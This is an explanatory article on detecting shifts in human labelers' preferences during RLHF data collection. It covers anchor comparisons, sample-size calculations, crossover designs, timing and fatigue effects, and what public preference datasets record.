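| All choice probabilities known, and labelers who don't plan ahead | Reward differences after each history if β is known, but not levels across histories | Elementary |
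| All choice probabilities known, and people who plan ahead in one environment | Rewards up to one free value per state | Cao and colleagues |
| People who plan ahead in several environments, with part of the state changing on its own | Still not the rewards up to one constant | Rolland and colleagues |

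## Collecting labels so that shifts can be measured

A developer who wants to know whether labelers' preferences shifted has to plan for it before labeling starts, because it's impossible afterward to randomize the order of comparisons or collect the answers labelers would have given earlier. Several useful precautions need no additional labels.

### OpenAI's check for labeler drift

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labelers' criteria as new people join and existing ones gain practice. Drift could lower agreement between labelers and researchers, or make one model's summaries more popular over time even though they were no better.

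To check for shifts in labelers' preferences, the researchers included in most batches comparisons between summaries by the posts' own authors and summaries from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The rate at which labelers preferred one kind to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise. The researchers don't give the rates, so readers can't calculate how large a shift the check would have caught.

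An anchor comparison normally stays identical across batches, but OpenAI kept only the type of comparison the same. Using new pairs keeps labelers from answering from memory and gives the reward model new information. However, the rate can then change because later posts are harder or the developer has improved the baseline. OpenAI trained several baselines during the project, so a strict check would have to use the same one throughout.

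### What a changed anchor rate shows

Suppose labelers choose the baseline's summary in 70% of the anchors in one batch and 65% in a later one. If the pairs are comparable and the drop is too large to be chance, the group's choice probabilities have changed. This change could have several causes.

| Cause | How it produces the fall | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New labelers | Half the labelers are new and choose the baseline 60% of the time, while the others stay at 70% | Calculate the rate for people who worked on both batches |
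| Less care | Everyone's consistency β has fallen by 27% | Add anchors with an obvious answer, where a rate of 90% would fall to 83% |
| Changed preference | Labelers now give more weight to something the baseline's summaries lack | Add anchors that differ mainly in one feature, such as length |

A steady rate doesn't rule out drift either. If the baseline's summaries are more accurate but less complete, and labelers come to care more about both qualities, the two changes can cancel.

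OpenAI's researchers also labeled some comparisons. On one subset, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A fall in agreement could mean that labelers had moved away from the researchers' standard, or that the researchers' standard had moved. OpenAI gave labelers regular feedback to bring their judgments closer to the researchers', so some movement in the anchor rate could have meant that the feedback was working.

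### How many anchors a project needs

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ between two batches, each batch needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

anchor comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 70% to 65%, this is 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,374.

| Fall in the anchor rate | Anchors needed in each batch |
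|---|---|
| 70% to 68% | 8,391 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,374 |
| 70% to 60% | 354 |
| 70% to 50% | 91 |

Two sets of 1,374 would be about 4% of the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI released. If many earlier batches have established the 70% rate precisely, the new batch needs only 676 comparisons. Using the same pairs in both batches can also save labels. For example, if labelers choose the baseline 95% of the time in half the pairs and 45% in the other half, and both rates fall by 5 points, 982 pairs are enough.

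The formula treats all answers as independent, but answers from one labeler tend to be alike. Suppose labelers' rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 50 different people label each batch. Even with unlimited anchors, a 5-point fall would go undetected about three times in ten because the two groups differ by chance. Comparing the same labelers across both batches avoids this because stable differences between labelers cancel.

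Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 14 batches separately against a known rate at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold or a single test for a trend across all the batches would reduce that chance.

### Orders, sides and repeats

| Design | What it reveals or removes | Additional labels |
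|---|---|---|
| A separate random order for each labeler | Reveals effects of position and earlier items | None |
| A random side for each response | Stops a habit of choosing one side from favoring either response | None |
| Hidden repeats | Reveal drift if flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other | One per repeat |
| Overlapping batches | Show how answers to the same pairs differ between periods | One per shared pair |
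| Shared timing | Stops the hour or day from favoring one model | None |
| Breaks at random times | Separate tiredness from lasting changes | None, but labelers need more paid time |
| Session caps | Remove the labels most affected by tiredness | None, but the project needs more sessions |

Giving each labeler the items in a separate random order lets a developer compare labels made at different positions and after different histories, as the identification results require. The developer has to save each order to make these comparisons. If the shuffled queue mixes outputs from old and new model versions, the labels from tired labelers won't all fall on one version.

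Recording which side each response appears on is worthwhile even when sides are assigned at random. In an earlier example, a labeler chose A 83% of the time when it was on the left and 65% when it was on the right. The log-odds are 1.60 and 0.60. Half their sum gives the reward difference, 1.10, and half their difference gives the side bias, 0.50. Pooling the choices without regard to side gave a reward difference of 1.04.

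Hidden repeats suit McNemar's test, which compares how many labels flipped in each direction. Repeats within a session can reveal fatigue, while repeats weeks apart are better for detecting slow drift and give labelers time to forget their first answers.

Overlapping batches would reveal the false gap between model versions that appears when labelers tire of detailed answers partway through a project. If the later batch in that example had included comparisons of versions 1 and 2, labelers would have reversed their earlier choice and preferred version 2.

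### Crossover designs

With random orders, chance determines which comparison follows which. A crossover design balances the orders deliberately. In a crossover trial, each patient receives several treatments in turn, and different groups receive them in different orders. In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published designs in which each treatment directly follows every other treatment equally often. Applied to labeling, such a design needs four groups of labelers for four comparisons.

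| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

Each comparison appears once in every position and comes right after each of the others once. A plain rotation (W-X-Y-Z, then X-Y-Z-W and so on) would also balance the positions, but Y would come right after X in three groups and never right after Z.

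Suppose Z contains an obvious factual error that makes labelers check facts more carefully in the next comparison. In Y, labelers choose the more accurate response 69% of the time in group 1, where Y follows Z, and 50% in the other groups. The carryover from Z to Y is therefore 0.80 in log-odds, which the plain rotation would have missed.

Group 1 also judges Y last, so tiredness or practice could contribute. If position has no effect, the design yields 16 choice probabilities, one per comparison in each group, and these determine the 4 reward differences and all 12 carryovers. If position matters, the developer needs another assumption, for example that Z has the same carryover on whichever comparison comes next. Even then, the average carryover can't be separated from any effect specific to coming first.

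The design adds no labels, but each estimate relies on a quarter of the labelers. Detecting the difference between 50% and 69% takes about 101 labelers per group, or roughly 400 in total. Detecting a difference between 70% and 65% would take about 5,500 labelers in total. A project with ten comparisons could use ten orders.

In crossover trials, where each patient gets more than one treatment, medical researchers usually leave a washout period so that the effects of one treatment can fade before the next begins. They avoid these trials for treatments that cure the patient, because a cured patient can't be used to test the second treatment. A break or a run of unrelated comparisons could serve as a washout for labelers, but a labeler who has learned to spot invented sources will still know how afterward. To measure lasting effects like this, the developer has to give different groups of labelers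 different experiences and keep the groups separate.

### Timing, breaks and Bing's recommendations

In April 2021, a quality score for one component of Bing's search fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, though it usually varied by only about 0.1 from day to day. Thomas and colleagues traced the drop to ratings from a few days, mostly by judges in a small number of countries. When they collected new ratings, the score returned to normal. Without them, Bing might have attributed the drop to its search engine. A major religious festival had begun as the score fell, so the judges may have been tired or hungry, but the researchers could not confirm this.

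Thomas and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Release labeling jobs at the same time of day and week where possible, and release the jobs for all competing systems together.
2. Have judges label some documents in more than one batch.
3. In side-by-side comparisons, show each system equally often on the left and the right.
4. Mix search queries within a session to reduce the influence of earlier items, and consider capping the number of items per session or day.
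5. Measure differences between judges and consider adjusting for them.
6. Look for all these effects, and report them along with how well the controls worked.

The list supplements *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which has 12 questions for people designing a labeling task. One question is whether labelers might rely too much on a particular reference point, such as an earlier item. There is good evidence for the problems that the recommendations address, but Thomas and colleagues leave tests of the corrections to future work.

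A session cap is also less effective if labelers have other work. On Microsoft's platform, more than half the judges worked on at least two kinds of task within any twelve-minute window. After reaching a cap on comparisons, a labeler might spend the next hour on something else and return just as tired. A cap also removes the late labels that would show how fatigue affects choices. To measure that effect, a developer could randomly assign labelers to take a break after either 50 or 100 comparisons, then compare the two groups' answers to comparisons 51 to 60.

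Abdulmumin and colleagues found that labelers agreed more on tweets they had labeled close together in time, so they recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. This would probably raise agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. For example, people who all label during the same festival may agree because they are all hungry. Labeling two models' outputs in the same window helps a developer compare them fairly, but to estimate what labelers usually prefer, the developer should spread each model's outputs evenly over many days.

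Abdulmumin and colleagues also suggest an alert when runs of identical labels average more than, say, 1.8 labels. A careful labeler could trigger it in a batch of mostly neutral tweets. The benchmark is clearer for comparisons that randomize which response appears on the left, because a labeler who doesn't favor either side produces runs of left or right choices that average 2 choices. Someone who chooses the left response 70% of the time averages 2.4.

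Their third suggestion is to have labelers relabel a small fixed set at the start of each batch. This can reveal drift between batches, but not tiredness later in a batch, because the set always comes first. Discussing the answers with labelers would also teach them the expected labels, which would make the set less useful for measuring drift.

### An audit of labelers' states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test their hypothesis that strained labelers favor immediate emotional validation. They make five predictions.

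| Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The longer labelers' total exposure to content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Each labeler's choices and exposure over time |
| Models show the pattern most for prompts about trauma or loneliness and least for neutral prompts | Model outputs |
| Models trained with different labelers under different conditions diverge most on emotional prompts | Outputs, plus information about the labelers |
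| On prompts about distress, affected models validate more and suggest ways of coping less | Outputs, plus information about the labelers |
| On borderline safety prompts, affected models lean toward support over standard refusals | Outputs, plus information about the labelers |

Only the first prediction is directly about labelers' choices. Even the companies' private records might not establish the cause, because labelers with more exposure also have more experience and may get different tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

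Detailed records could help show what causes any strain on labelers. If it comes from moderating disturbing content, labelers' choices should depend on their earlier assignments. If it comes from the comparisons themselves, their choices should drift within a session as they see more sensitive prompts. The hypothesis would be weaker if records that identify each labeler showed no drift within sessions.

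The planned pilot uses only model outputs. It would collect 3,000 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an open model, with five responses to each of 200 prompts at each of three training stages. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether strain caused the style. GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons for Tulu's preference training, so a change in style at that stage would be weak evidence about tired or distressed people.

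### What response times could add

Response times might help a developer tell a weaker preference from less careful work. Echenique and colleagues use a drift-diffusion model, where "drift" is the speed at which evidence builds up, not a change in preferences. The labeler gathers evidence until the evidence favors one response by a threshold b. If the two responses differ in value by v, the labeler chooses the better one with probability σ(2bv). A more careful labeler has a higher threshold, so they take longer and choose more consistently.

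In this model, the average decision time is (b/v)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of choosing the better response. Suppose p falls from 70% to 65%. Decisions take about 3% longer if the cause is a smaller value difference, but about 45% less time if the labeler has lowered their threshold. Decision times can therefore distinguish the two causes even though the choice probabilities are the same.

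Real response times are harder to interpret because they also include reading, which may take much longer than deciding. Echenique and colleagues study differences between people who share one threshold, not changes within a person. Applying the idea to drift would therefore require labeler identities and a way to adjust for reading speed. They note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, although doing so would cost almost nothing.

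### What public datasets record

| Dataset | Labeler identity | Time | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 33,000 comparisons from 2023 | Anonymized user ID | Timestamp | Recoverable from timestamps for the released votes |
| LMArena, 140,000 votes from 2025 | Session ID, with no user ID among the listed key fields | No timestamp among the listed key fields | Position within a session |
| PRISM, 8,011 conversations from 2023 | User ID | Date, time and length of each conversation | Recoverable from timestamps and turn numbers |

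LMSYS (2023) cleaned the first dataset before releasing it, so a user's sequence may have gaps. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created PRISM, whose fields appear in a copy on Hugging Face. It has 1,500 participants with about five conversations per person, which is enough to look for early changes but not for the effects of weeks of labeling.

The newer dataset, from LMArena (2025), records the order of votes within a continuous conversation. About 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation, so no earlier vote in it could have affected them. In later votes, all Gemini models did worse and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better.

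This doesn't show that voters' preferences changed. After each vote, the site reveals the models' names, draws two new models and usually gives both the winning response as context. The models therefore receive different input in later rounds. The decline for two Gemini models was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. People who keep voting may also differ from those who stop after one round.

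Repeats are hard to study in these data because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. But LMArena reports that the weight voters gave to style was fairly stable over time, which is mildly reassuring.

LMArena also anchors its scores by fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. This makes scores from different months easier to compare, but it doesn't detect drift in voters' preferences. If voters came to dislike Mixtral's style, every other model would seem to improve.

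### Cost and disclosure

Each repeated label uses money that could buy a label for a new prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000. In 2020, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, although taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

But OpenAI drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool for calibration, and some of these could also serve as anchors. If anchors took up 4% of a $500,000 contract, they would cost about $20,000. Smaller checks are still useful, although they detect only larger shifts. With 100 anchors in each of two batches, a developer can reliably detect a fall from 70% to 51%. With 100 in each of 14 batches, the developer can detect a fall of about 7 points by comparing the first seven batches with the last seven.

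Finding drift doesn't mean a developer should discard the affected labels. OpenAI's attempts to filter its data generally made the reward model less accurate, and keeping even low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. The developer could instead use an anchor check to decide when to revise the instructions or let the reward model vary with time.

Outsiders know little about which of these checks AI companies use. Lambert's 2026 lecture lists drift during and after labeling among the reasons preferences don't fit standard utility theory. It also calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training. Labs normally keep their labeling instructions private, and contracts often restrict the release of the data. Meta's 2026 account of its chat model does disclose that the questions for annotators changed between versions, the kind of change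 anchors could help measure. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of open human preference data released with the collection method.
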